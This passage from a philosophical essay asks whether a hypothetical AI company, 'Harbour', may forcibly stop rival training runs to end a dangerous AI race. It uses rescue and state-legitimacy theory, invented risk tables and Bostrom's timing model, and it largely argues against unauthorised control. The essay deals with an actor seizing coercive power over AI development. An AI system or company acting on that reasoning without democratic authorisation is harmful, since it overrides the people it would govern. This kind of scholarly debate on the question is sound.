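Harbour must also consider the alternatives together, because it could be likely that at least one will work even if each is unlikely to. Suppose that a national law, a treaty, mutual deterrence and a voluntary agreement each have a 20% chance of ending the race. If their chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one will work. They aren't fully independent, because mistrust between the United States and China could defeat several of them at once, so the true figure would be lower.

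The weekend might change the odds of a treaty. With the runs stopped, governments would have time to negotiate and a vivid reason to do so, in which case the weekend might be necessary but not the ban. Or Harbour might alarm governments so much that they put their best engineers to work on defeating it, as Critch would expect, making a treaty less likely than before.

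## How much may be taken from the people rescued, and from whom?

Even if no treaty or law would come in time, Harbour may not do whatever it takes to end the race. Wellman's third claim is that states can protect people without placing unreasonable burdens on those they coerce, and a steward needs a similar claim about its own rescue. A rescuer may reasonably borrow someone's car for an afternoon but not cut off their arm, and most of what states and stewards take lies between these two.

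Klosko thinks rescue justifies much less than Wellman needs. You ought to ruin expensive shoes to save a drowning child, but you don't have to run into a burning building that may collapse. Klosko calls a duty "weak" if it lapses once it demands too much, and by Wellman's own account the samaritan duty is weak. Yet states collect heavy taxes and sometimes send people to war. If you don't have to enter the burning building, it is hard to see why you must fight, and perhaps die, for millions of strangers.

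Klosko mainly attacks the duty to obey, but his objection also counts against the permission to coerce. If Cathy has no duty to give up her car for good, Beth at least needs some further reason for keeping it, even if Beth may sometimes take more from Cathy than Cathy ought to give.

### Gross and net cost

Wellman subtracts what people get back from what they give up. Suppose, with invented figures, that $5,000 is the most the state may take from Dana for other people's sake if she gets nothing back. She pays $12,000 a year for police, courts and an army, which is her gross cost. Without them she would be $40,000 a year worse off, so she gains $28,000 on balance and has no net cost.

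Klosko objected that this brings back paternalism, and Dana's case shows he was partly right. The danger to Dana's neighbours is enough to justify taking $5,000. The state may take the other $7,000 only because she benefits as well. If she wants the protection, there seems to be little wrong with this, because her net loss is less than $12,000. But if she would rather defend herself, the state is justifying the extra $7,000 by a benefit she doesn't want. That is paternalism, even though the reason for taxing her at all is still the danger to others.

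Wellman could drop the subtraction and let the state take only $5,000 from each person. That might pay for the police but not for an army, and it would hardly justify conscription.

Klosko (2004), in *Duties to assist others and political obligations*, argues that anyone who defends the state by appealing to rescue should also accept the fairness argument. The claim that Dana must help others by supporting the state assumes that those people have a strong interest in protection and that only a state can provide it. But then Dana has the same interest and can't get protection elsewhere either, so it would be unfair for her to enjoy it without paying her share. Klosko would therefore use fairness to require people to pay for the protection they receive, and the samaritan principle to cover help for people who can give little in return.

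A steward might appeal to this combination and argue that, because everyone would gain from the end of a dangerous race, perhaps everyone owes a fair share of the burden, even a heavy one. But Dana might agree that she needs protection and still want it in a different form. Klosko answers that the societies we are most likely to consider legitimate choose the form democratically, so the majority's preferences outweigh hers. Harbour can't give this answer because nobody voted for its ban.

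### Taking from people who create the danger

Cathy did nothing to endanger Amy, but AI developers do endanger others. In *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence*, Renzo (2011) bases a theory of the state on this difference.

Renzo imagines twenty people in a lifeboat who can reach land only if they all row. Fifteen want to row. The other five refuse because they wrongly believe the current will carry the boat to land before the food runs out. If the five weren't on board, the boat would be lighter and the fifteen could row it to land, so by refusing to row, the five put the others' lives in danger. Renzo thinks self-defence permits the fifteen to force them to row. An honest mistake may make the five less blameworthy, but the others still have the right to defend themselves.

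He contrasts this with breaking into someone's cottage to avoid freezing to death. The owner didn't cause the cold, so the justification is necessity, as it is when Beth takes Cathy's car.

Renzo thinks the dangers of the state of nature come from people living next to one another without common rules, whereas Wellman describes them as if they existed independently of the people in it, like the cold. Someone who refuses to accept the rules is therefore threatening her neighbours, not merely failing to rescue them. This argument should appeal to libertarians, who all accept a duty not to harm others, though some deny any duty to help them.

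The argument is strained when applied to a peaceful person who wants nothing to do with the state, but it fits an AI developer well. In the invented table, a developer that rushes while its rival is careful raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10%, even if it sincerely believes its system is safe. So Harbour may take more from such a company than Beth may take from Cathy. Losing a training run worth a billion dollars would be an unreasonable cost for a bystander, but it may be a reasonable one for a company whose run endangers everybody.

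Renzo's theory also limits Harbour. If the fifteen were mistaken and the boat would have reached land anyway, he says they would have had no right to force the five to row, though they might have an excuse. This standard is stricter than one that judges a rescuer by her evidence. Under it, if a rival's run was in fact safe, Harbour can't justify disabling it as self-defence, even if the evidence was alarming.

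Harbour also may not take more than it needs. Renzo considers a boat that needs only eighteen rowers. The fifteen may then demand the work of only three people, either by choosing three of the five by lottery or by making each of the five do three-fifths of one rower's work. Suppose that ten similar companies could make the world safe by giving up 60% of their combined computing power. Harbour should then take 60% from each or choose six companies to close by lottery, but it may not close the six it likes least.

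Harbour must also decide who counts as creating the danger. The executive who orders a reckless run does, and so probably do the engineers who carry it out knowing the risk. The investors and the chip supplier are harder cases. A cleaner at the data centre contributes almost nothing, and neither does someone who pays $20 a month to use a chatbot. Harbour will have a reason to count as many people as it can, since it may take more from those who create the danger than from bystanders. But it also has to count itself, because it gained its lead by racing.

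### Putting the risk on the people saved

Most people don't create the danger but stand to gain from the rescue. Some philosophers think that standing to gain weakens their protection against the rescue's side effects. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia and Kosovo from high altitude, losing nobody in combat but killing an estimated 500 civilians. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that NATO was entitled to impose some of the war's harms on Kosovo's Albanian civilians, because as a group they would gain from the war.

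Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues that people harmed in a justified rescue may have a claim to compensation even if it saved their lives. In earlier work she questioned whether benefiting from a rescue makes it permissible to expose them to extra risk.

Somebody has pushed a man off a cliff, and he is hanging from the edge. She agrees that if the rescuer has to break either his arm or a passer-by's, it should be his, because he will still be much better off. But suppose one way of pulling him up has a 50% chance of dropping him, and another has a 50% chance of dislodging a rock that will kill the passer-by. If he falls, he will have gained nothing to make up for his death. And he is in danger only because someone wronged him, so she thinks his prospect of surviving doesn't give the rescuer a reason to put the risk on him. She would let the rescuer toss a coin to choose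 between them.

This is hard to accept. The man will certainly die without rescue, so the first method can only improve his chances, while the second endangers a woman who was safe. The argument is stronger when the person who would otherwise bear the risk helped cause the danger.

Harbour did help to cause it. Suppose that the race has raised the chance of catastrophe to 20%, and that careful developers would have kept it at 2%. Harbour could end the race with a quick plan that leaves everyone with a risk of 7%, or with a slower plan that leaves them with 3% but loses Harbour its lead. Compared with the race, the quick plan makes everyone 13 points safer, so they have little to complain about. But Eggert argues that we should sometimes compare a harm with what people ought to have done, not with what would otherwise have happened. Harbour and its rivals ought to have kept the risk at 2%,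 and the quick plan leaves everyone five points worse off than that. Harbour can't use the 13 points as a reason for choosing the quick plan, just as an arsonist who carries tenants out of a burning building can't charge them for it.

McMahan could reply that everybody's chances improve before anyone knows who will die. But killing some members of a group to save the rest differs from breaking a man's arm to save his own life, because the people who die gain nothing. The improvement in everybody's chances may show that a risk is fair within the group, but not that the group should bear a risk that the rescuer could bear instead.

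### What the hiker owes

In an example by Joel Feinberg, a blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, and waits out the storm, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Most people think she may do this but should pay the owner back. If the storm had cancelled his right to the furniture, she wouldn't owe him anything. Her debt suggests that he still had the right, although she was justified in overriding it.

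Harbour would owe many debts of this kind. It should compensate the owner of a harmless weather model that it cuts off, and the laid-off cleaner. A company that was endangering everybody has a much weaker claim to compensation, just as a mugger can't expect his victim to pay for his watch if she breaks it while defending herself.

It is less clear who should pay. The hiker both damages the cabin and benefits from it, but Beth takes the car and Amy benefits. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021) argues that the people who benefit have a special duty to compensate the person whose rights the rescuer overrode. On this view, Amy should pay for the petrol. In *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that if an unjust aggressor can't or won't compensate civilians harmed in a just war, the duty falls on those who authorised or caused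 the harm and also benefited from it. Eggert agrees that the person who caused the harm isn't necessarily the one who should pay.

Suppose the owner of the weather model loses $40 million. The reckless developers whose racing made the rescue necessary should probably pay first. Harbour has no good excuse for leaving others to pay, since it raced, cut off the model, and gained from the ban. If none of them could pay, the eight billion people who benefited could cover the loss for half a cent each.

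Paying compensation may even be a condition of the permission to coerce. Harbour can end the race by stopping the weather model whether or not it pays the model's owner. Paying does less harm, so the necessity condition rules out a plan to stop the model and never pay.

Money can't make up for a death, however. Harms that nobody can repair should probably count more heavily when a rescuer is deciding whether to act. If a rescuer owed the dead nothing because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, then breaking a man's finger would leave a larger debt to him than killing him.

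### What a halt would cost

The main costs of ending an AI race by force fall on different people, and money can make up for only some of them.

| What people lose | Who loses most | Could anyone make it good? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines that would have come sooner | People who are already ill | Not for those who die waiting |
| Privacy, as the steward watches for large runs | Researchers and companies at first, then more people | Only in part |
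| Jobs and savings | Staff, suppliers and investors | Mostly, with money |
| Control over their own laws | Citizens of countries the steward overrules | Only by giving it back |
| Peace, if a government fights back | People near the fighting | Not for those who die |

Some of these burdens would grow with time. A month without a job is easier to bear than ten years without the industry one worked in, and a country may get used to having no say over its own computers. Bostrom (2026) lists similar dangers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A recession might make people more hostile to one another, countries might fight over accusations of cheating, and a temporary pause might become permanent.

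Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer slows down by itself and uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. Harbour instead keeps its own lead and makes everyone else pause.

#### Counting the deaths

The harm from delay is the easiest to quantify. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If we assume, purely for illustration, that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a halt that delayed it by ten years would lead to about 60 million deaths that it could have prevented.

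That is 0.75% of eight billion people. If we count only people now alive, the halt is worth it provided it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In the invented table, ending the race reduces it by 18 points, 24 times as much. The tenth is only a guess. A ban on the largest training runs might still let researchers look for medicines with existing systems, in which case the delay would do less harm.

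Bostrom expects far more from AI. He compares building a superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill him. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would make everyone as unlikely to die in any year as a healthy 20-year-old is today, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, people would live longer on average if it were launched at once than if it were never launched, as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If people who survived the launch gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

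Harbour wants to delay the launch, not rule it out forever. In Bostrom's model for this case, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year until the launch, a rate he chose to match an average of 40 remaining years. If an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a halt would reduce this to 2%, launching now gives people about 1,120 more years of life on average. Halting for five years gives about 1,215 and halting for ten gives about 1,077, so the halt stops being worthwhile after a little over eight years.

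But if everyone had a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's daily figure. The model gives the right average lifespans but too many early deaths, so it overstates the harm of a short delay. If 62 million people died each year, about 8% of those now alive would die during the ten-year halt. Even if AI would have prevented nearly all of these deaths, people would live about another 1,275 years on average with the halt, compared with 1,120 with an immediate launch.

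This result gives a steward only weak support, because small changes to the assumptions can reverse it. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less once they already expect to live a long time, and points out that few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because it leaves out future generations. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

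Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He guesses that if you offered the average person a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, she would think you were mad. He calls it a kind of paternalism to reply that she doesn't understand her own interests. His complaint also applies to a steward who does the same calculation and decides that everyone must wait, although waiting for a new technology is a much smaller imposition than a risk of extinction.

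### Why the total doesn't settle what one person must bear

In the first calculation, a ten-year halt imposes an average of 0.75 percentage points of risk on each person, but hardly anybody bears the average. Lina is 20 and healthy, and will probably lose nothing. Omar is 80 and will die of his illness unless researchers find a drug soon. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence early than people who are comfortable and secure.

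The samaritan principle requires the burden to be reasonable for each person. Wellman doesn't let Beth take Cathy's arm to save Amy's life, even though an arm is a small loss compared with a life. Similarly, even if 60 million deaths are a small loss compared with the benefit of ending the race, and Omar's is a minute part of that loss, a steward has to be able to justify the loss of Omar's life to Omar himself. It isn't enough to tell him that a great many other people will be safer.

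If that meant that nobody could ever have to die for lack of a medicine, Omar could forbid any halt. But what the steward takes from him, unlike Cathy's arm, never belonged to him. If an ambulance were rushing Omar to hospital at full speed through a crowded market, a police officer who stopped it might cause his death. Yet Omar never had a right to reach the hospital through the market, so the officer wouldn't have taken anything that belonged to him. In the same way, Omar has no right to a medicine that a company can produce in time only by putting everybody else in danger.

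This answer doesn't apply to the people who might die in a war over Harbour's ban. They have a right not to be bombed, and they may never have trained an AI or bought one. Suppose the ban creates a 1% chance of a war that would destroy the city where Lina lives. It then adds about 1 percentage point to her risk of dying, while ending the race removes 18. The rescue still makes her safer overall, but Harbour would need a much better reason to put her in a new danger than to make her wait.

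The ambulance example also justifies only as much of Omar's delay as safety requires. Suppose Harbour's ban stops a system that designs drugs and endangers nobody. This is like an officer stopping every ambulance in the city because some of them drive through the market. Omar has a serious complaint, and Harbour can't answer it by pointing to the danger of the race. It would have to check which systems are safe and let them run, as quickly as it can. If it doesn't want to pay for the inspectors, it is risking his life to save money.

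## Who may act as rescuer?

Even if a steward would be entitled to stop the race, and would take no more from anyone than it should, it doesn't follow that Harbour may be the steward. Wellman's three claims concern the good that states do, the lack of any substitute and the burden on the people they coerce. They don't help us choose between several possible rescuers. That question doesn't come up in the car case, because only Beth is there to help.

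### Why this state and not another

Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, illustrates the particularity requirement by supposing that the laws of France and New Zealand are both just. If everyone simply has a duty to support just institutions, a New Zealander has as much reason to support the French courts as her own. Yet most people think she has a special tie to New Zealand. A consent theorist can explain the tie by saying that she agreed to New Zealand's laws but not to France's, but Wellman has given up consent as the basis of the duty.

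Simmons also objects that people can't create a duty for someone just by starting a good institution and declaring that it covers him. He imagines people in Montana setting up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which finds philosophers jobs, pays them unemployment benefit and charges them fair dues. One day it expands eastward and sends Simmons a bill. He is a philosopher and might even gain from the institute, but he thinks he owes it nothing.

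Wellman bases his reply on his claims, made about the duty to obey, that each territory needs one set of rules and that it is unfair for anyone to choose her own way to help while her neighbours obey. In a passage that Maltais quotes, Wellman says that part of each citizen's sacrifice is "having virtually no say in determining how one must sacrifice".

Philosophers disagree about how well Wellman's theory meets this objection. Knowles (2012), in *Good Samaritans and Good Government*, amends the theory and defends the amended version against several objections, including this one. Maltais, in *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, thinks that no theory based on a general duty to help people can tie citizens to their own state as tightly as Wellman wants, so we should keep the theory and accept a looser tie. Theories based on consent, fairness or shared identity explain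 the tie better, but he argues that a state couldn't do its job under them because they leave out some residents or some laws, or let people drop out when it suits them.

Maltais argues that if people could leave a common arrangement whenever they liked, the powerful would threaten to leave to get better terms. This argument applies even better to AI developers than to taxpayers. A leading AI company that was free to leave could refuse any limit on training runs that its next model would exceed.

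### Several rescuers at once

Wellman's answer works best where there is already a state. Waldron considers places where rivals claim the same territory, such as parts of Northern Ireland where the IRA punished muggers and handed out welfare alongside the British state. He asks what people would owe if both were just, though he doesn't suggest that they were. Each body could have reasonable rules, but nobody could follow both sets.

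Waldron requires an institution to be just and able to do what it claims to do, and there must be a good reason to recognise it instead of its rivals. The reason can be that it is dominant and nobody challenges it or, if there is a contest, that it is stronger or more people support it. Similarly, people in some countries drive on the right because everybody else there does.

Suppose another company, Lantern, can also disable training runs. Harbour bans all runs above a certain size except its own. Lantern bans any run, whatever its size, that hasn't passed Lantern's tests. Either rule alone might end the race. With both in force, a developer could obey Harbour and still lose its computers to Lantern, and Lantern would probably want to stop Harbour's own training. The two companies would be in the same position as Wellman's feuding protection agencies.

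Waldron's reasons for choosing the dominant body make sense for someone who already lives under a government, but they make a dangerous rule when companies know it in advance. If the strongest company, or the first to act, may become the steward, each company has a new reason to be the strongest or the first.

In the invented table of two developers, a developer that counts a catastrophe as minus 100 does better by being careful. This changes if everyone will accept the winner as steward and the developer values that position at 25 points. A developer that rushes against a careful rival wins, and two that behave alike have an even chance. If its rival is careful, the developer now averages 21.5 by rushing and 18.1 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it averages −6.8 by rushing and −8.2 by being careful. It therefore rushes in both cases, although it fears a catastrophe as much as before.

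The calculation supports Scott Alexander's view that good people wouldn't race each other to carry out a rescue. If the developer also gets the 25 points when its rival becomes steward, being careful again scores higher, by 30.3 to 21.5 and by 14.3 to 3.2. But each developer would have to trust the other with power over everybody, and developers who trusted each other that much would have little need for a steward.

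People at the scene of a road accident follow a better rule. Whoever gets there first helps until the ambulance arrives, and then gives way. Arriving first doesn't entitle her to keep the paramedics from the patient. Under this rule, Harbour may act first, but it must give way to a government or group of governments with a better claim. A dishonest company could still act first and then refuse to give way. But a company that meant to follow the rule would have much less to gain from winning, and one that refused to promise beforehand to follow it would be warning the others.

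Waldron goes further than this rule in one respect. He argues that an organisation can, morally speaking, simply impose itself on people. He thinks the Institute in Montana can't make philosophers pay because justice doesn't require anybody to help philosophers. But if the same people ran the only effective organisation for the homeless, and the homeless were owed more than they were getting, he thinks perhaps we would all have to send the money, though he admits that this is uncomfortable.

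Harbour's supporters might welcome this conclusion, since preventing a catastrophe matters at least as much as housing people. But Waldron thinks an institution must also share out political power justly, and that for most of us this means settling disagreements by a vote among everyone subject to it. Harbour lets nobody vote, so to rely on Waldron it has to open its decisions to the people it coerces, including those who would vote to end the ban.

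### A steward that favours its own

Governments favour some people over others, which weakens the reason for preferring a government to a company as steward. Renzo shows why this is a problem for Wellman by changing a case in which Beth, a doctor with one free seat, ought to take the stranger in greater danger. In Renzo's version, Amy, who would survive a delay, is Beth's daughter, and Beth takes her instead.

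Renzo expects most people to think Beth is justified, but her justification comes from being Amy's mother, not from the samaritan principle. He thinks states behave like Beth. Italy spends far more on poor Italians than on starving people abroad, and hardly anyone objects. So Renzo doubts that Wellman can explain why Italy should put Italians first, though Wellman may be able to explain why Italians should support Italy.

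Wellman replies that helping compatriots is less of a burden on balance, because they help to keep one's own country stable. Renzo answers that once the country is stable, a taxpayer who isn't poor gains nothing more when the money goes to poor compatriots rather than to poor foreigners. Wellman also says that large inequalities do more harm within a country than between countries. For example, a poor farmer could hardly win a Senate seat against somebody who owns newspapers and television stations. Renzo thinks a limit on campaign spending would solve that much more cheaply, leaving most of the money for people in greater need.

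Wellman adds that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their neighbours, so a poor person in a rich country needs more than an equally poor person elsewhere. Renzo imagines a rich country whose poorest citizens own houses but can't afford the swimming pools that most others have, and a poor country where most people have neither a job nor a house. If the gap in the rich country were greater in relative terms, Wellman's argument would seem to require the poor country to send aid to the rich one.

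The samaritan principle may therefore allow a national steward less favouritism than an ordinary government shows. A mother may surely drive her own car to save her daughter first, but Beth is using Cathy's car. It is harder to see why Cathy should have to give up her car, without being asked, for a passenger who would have survived anyway while another patient dies on the pavement. A government that taxes its own citizens to protect them first is somewhat like the mother, but one that disables foreign laboratories is, like Beth, using other people's property.

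Suppose a country of 300 million people can end the race in two ways. One plan leaves everybody in the world with a 3% chance of being killed. The other leaves the country's own citizens with a 2% chance and everyone else with 5%, because any war it provoked would be fought abroad. The race carries a 20% risk, so both plans make everyone safer. But compared with the first plan, the second on average saves 3 million of the country's citizens and kills 154 million more people elsewhere. If the government chose the second plan, it couldn't say that it took over foreign laboratories in order to rescue whoever was in danger, even though foreigners would still be safer than under the race.

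Maltais thinks too much favouritism also weakens a government's claim on its own citizens. If citizens must obey because others need protection, the government can't ignore people abroad who need it too. When it does, he thinks citizens might be justified in sending abroad a little of what they owe in tax, provided this doesn't threaten stability. He doesn't require complete impartiality, and lets a country keep enough to give its own people the essentials. But a steward that shared the benefits of AI with people abroad would give everyone, including its own citizens, better evidence that it was carrying out a rescue.

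### The rescuer who helped to start the fire

Harbour, unlike Beth, helped to create the emergency. To see what difference this makes, imagine a house on fire with a child at an upstairs window. To save the child, someone has to park a car under the window and climb onto its roof, and the fire will destroy the car. The rescuer could be a passer-by, a driver who caused the fire by carelessly crashing into a gas pipe, or an arsonist who lit it on purpose. A neighbour's car is parked in the street with the keys in it.

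If it is the only car, any of the three may take it. The child is in the same danger whoever comes, and if we forbade the arsonist to use the car, the child would suffer for the arsonist's crime.

If each of them also has his own car, the passer-by might fairly toss a coin to decide between it and the neighbour's. The careless driver should use his own. The arsonist should use his own even if it is worth ten times as much as the neighbour's, because he should not save his property at the expense of someone he has already put in danger. The duty to rescue also grows with fault. Few people would say that the passer-by has to enter the house if the roof might fall in, but we could expect the careless driver to take a bigger risk, and the arsonist a bigger one still.

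So a rescuer's fault doesn't always remove his permission to impose burdens on others, but it does narrow that permission whenever he could bear the burden himself. The arsonist also has the weakest claim to be in charge. If there is a competent passer-by, the arsonist should follow her instructions, and she has good reason to watch him.

The Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that influenced many American states, allows people to break the law to prevent a greater harm. But someone who recklessly caused the danger can't use this defence against a charge for which recklessness is enough to convict. If a camper recklessly lets his fire get out of control and burns a strip of someone's field to stop it, he may escape conviction for burning the field on purpose but still be guilty of recklessly damaging property.

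The rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 are stricter. A state can't plead necessity at all if it contributed to the situation. The International Court of Justice had applied this idea in 1997, when Hungary claimed that ecological dangers justified its decision to abandon work on a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The court wasn't convinced that a necessity had existed, and added that Hungary couldn't have relied on one anyway because it had helped to bring the situation about.

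Even a rule this strict need not require a guilty state to let the disaster happen. The state can act and then answer for the breach, much as the arsonist should save the child and then go to prison. But it would not have the standing of an innocent rescuer, and a government that has encouraged its companies to race would have less reason to hope that it can later cite the danger of the race to justify overriding other countries' rights.

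The necessity condition requires Harbour to become careful itself before it interferes with anyone else's computers. In the invented table, a developer can halve the risk this way without coercing anybody. Harbour should also give up its lead if the rescue would work without it. A company that disables other people's runs while continuing its own is like the driver who takes the neighbour's car to spare his own. Once Harbour has become careful, it may still have to coerce its rivals to remove the rest of the danger.

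### "Others would build it anyway"

The leading laboratories don't believe they caused the danger. Anthropic has defended its work by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than developers who care less. A safety-minded laboratory might say that the danger was already growing when it entered the field.

The best version of this defence is that the company is like firefighters who light a small fire in front of a big one to deprive it of fuel. A careful laboratory at the front of the race can study dangerous systems early, show competitors that safeguards are affordable, and inform governments about what is coming. If it withdrew, the race would go on with a more careless leader.

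Firefighters who light a backfire have to know that the big fire is coming, keep their own fire under control, and avoid lighting so many that they become the danger. Competition makes these conditions harder to meet. Each of four laboratories might be willing to stop if the other three did, but continue because they haven't stopped. Each can truthfully say that someone else would build the technology anyway, though that isn't true of the four together.

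In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, safety counts against a team's score. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.5 therefore beats a rival at 0.25 only if its capability is more than 0.25 higher, which is a quarter of the whole scale when the maximum is 1. So a careful laboratory has to outpace its rivals in the same race that makes them hurry. The model leaves out the possibility that real customers and governments prefer a safer product, which would make a careful laboratory's position easier.

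OpenAI's 2018 charter included a rule similar to the one about the ambulance. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This would have let two good rescuers avoid racing each other to the end. But OpenAI itself would have judged whether a rival was close enough, careful enough and had the right values. A company rarely thinks highly of its competitors' values, and it has more to lose by stepping aside when it is more likely to win.

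Anthropic made a different kind of promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it requires of itself, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge and decided it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its favour, a careful company that stops while a careless one catches up may leave everybody in more danger, and Anthropic did voluntarily delay part of a training run in November.

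Still, only one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause. None would have to when the race was close, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest. The condition can be reasonable for one company, but it would not work as a rule for all of them. This is a reason to give someone the power to make them pause together, and Anthropic's chief executive now wants the law to do that.

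Even a sound defence of coercion does not show that a steward has the authority to use it. The firefighters may light their small fire because the town has a fire brigade and has appointed them to it. If a stranger who turns out to be skilled does the same on other people's land, we may be grateful but still want to know who authorised him.

### Who authorised them?

The philosopher Seth Lazar puts this question to companies whose software, such as social networks and chatbots, shapes how people deal with one another. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, holds that anyone with power over others must be able to say what the power is for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to have it. He thinks the companies that train chatbots mostly work on the first of these. They try to give their models good values but settle questions of safety by themselves and largely in private.

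A good record doesn't settle who may act as rescuer. Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and Lazar thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures excellent. But he denies that it has any authority to govern, because it exists by Facebook's decision. A panel of wise people whom Harbour appointed to supervise its ban would lack authority for the same reason. Lazar thinks authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

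Waldron uses popular support to choose between institutions that people may already have a duty to support. He thinks it can be enough that most people would clearly prefer one of them if asked, much as a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed. Lazar, by contrast, thinks the community itself must grant the authority. A reliable poll might therefore satisfy Waldron, provided Harbour then let people vote on its decisions, but Lazar would require a democratic body to have appointed Harbour.

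Lazar does allow an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something important enough. He thinks these should be rare, and that the powerful have no need to override people's objections if they could answer them without giving up too much. The exception could cover Harbour's weekend, since Wellman claims only a permission to coerce and Harbour may have no time to ask. It is much harder to apply to the ban, because a company that decides month after month who may train AI is governing.

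The exception is also narrower for a rescuer who saw the emergency coming. Beth had no warning of Amy's seizure. But a laboratory that expects the race to leave one company in control, and spends years trying to be that company, has time to tell a legislature what it might one day be able to do and ask what it should do then. If it never asks, it can't reasonably claim at the last minute that there was no time to do so.
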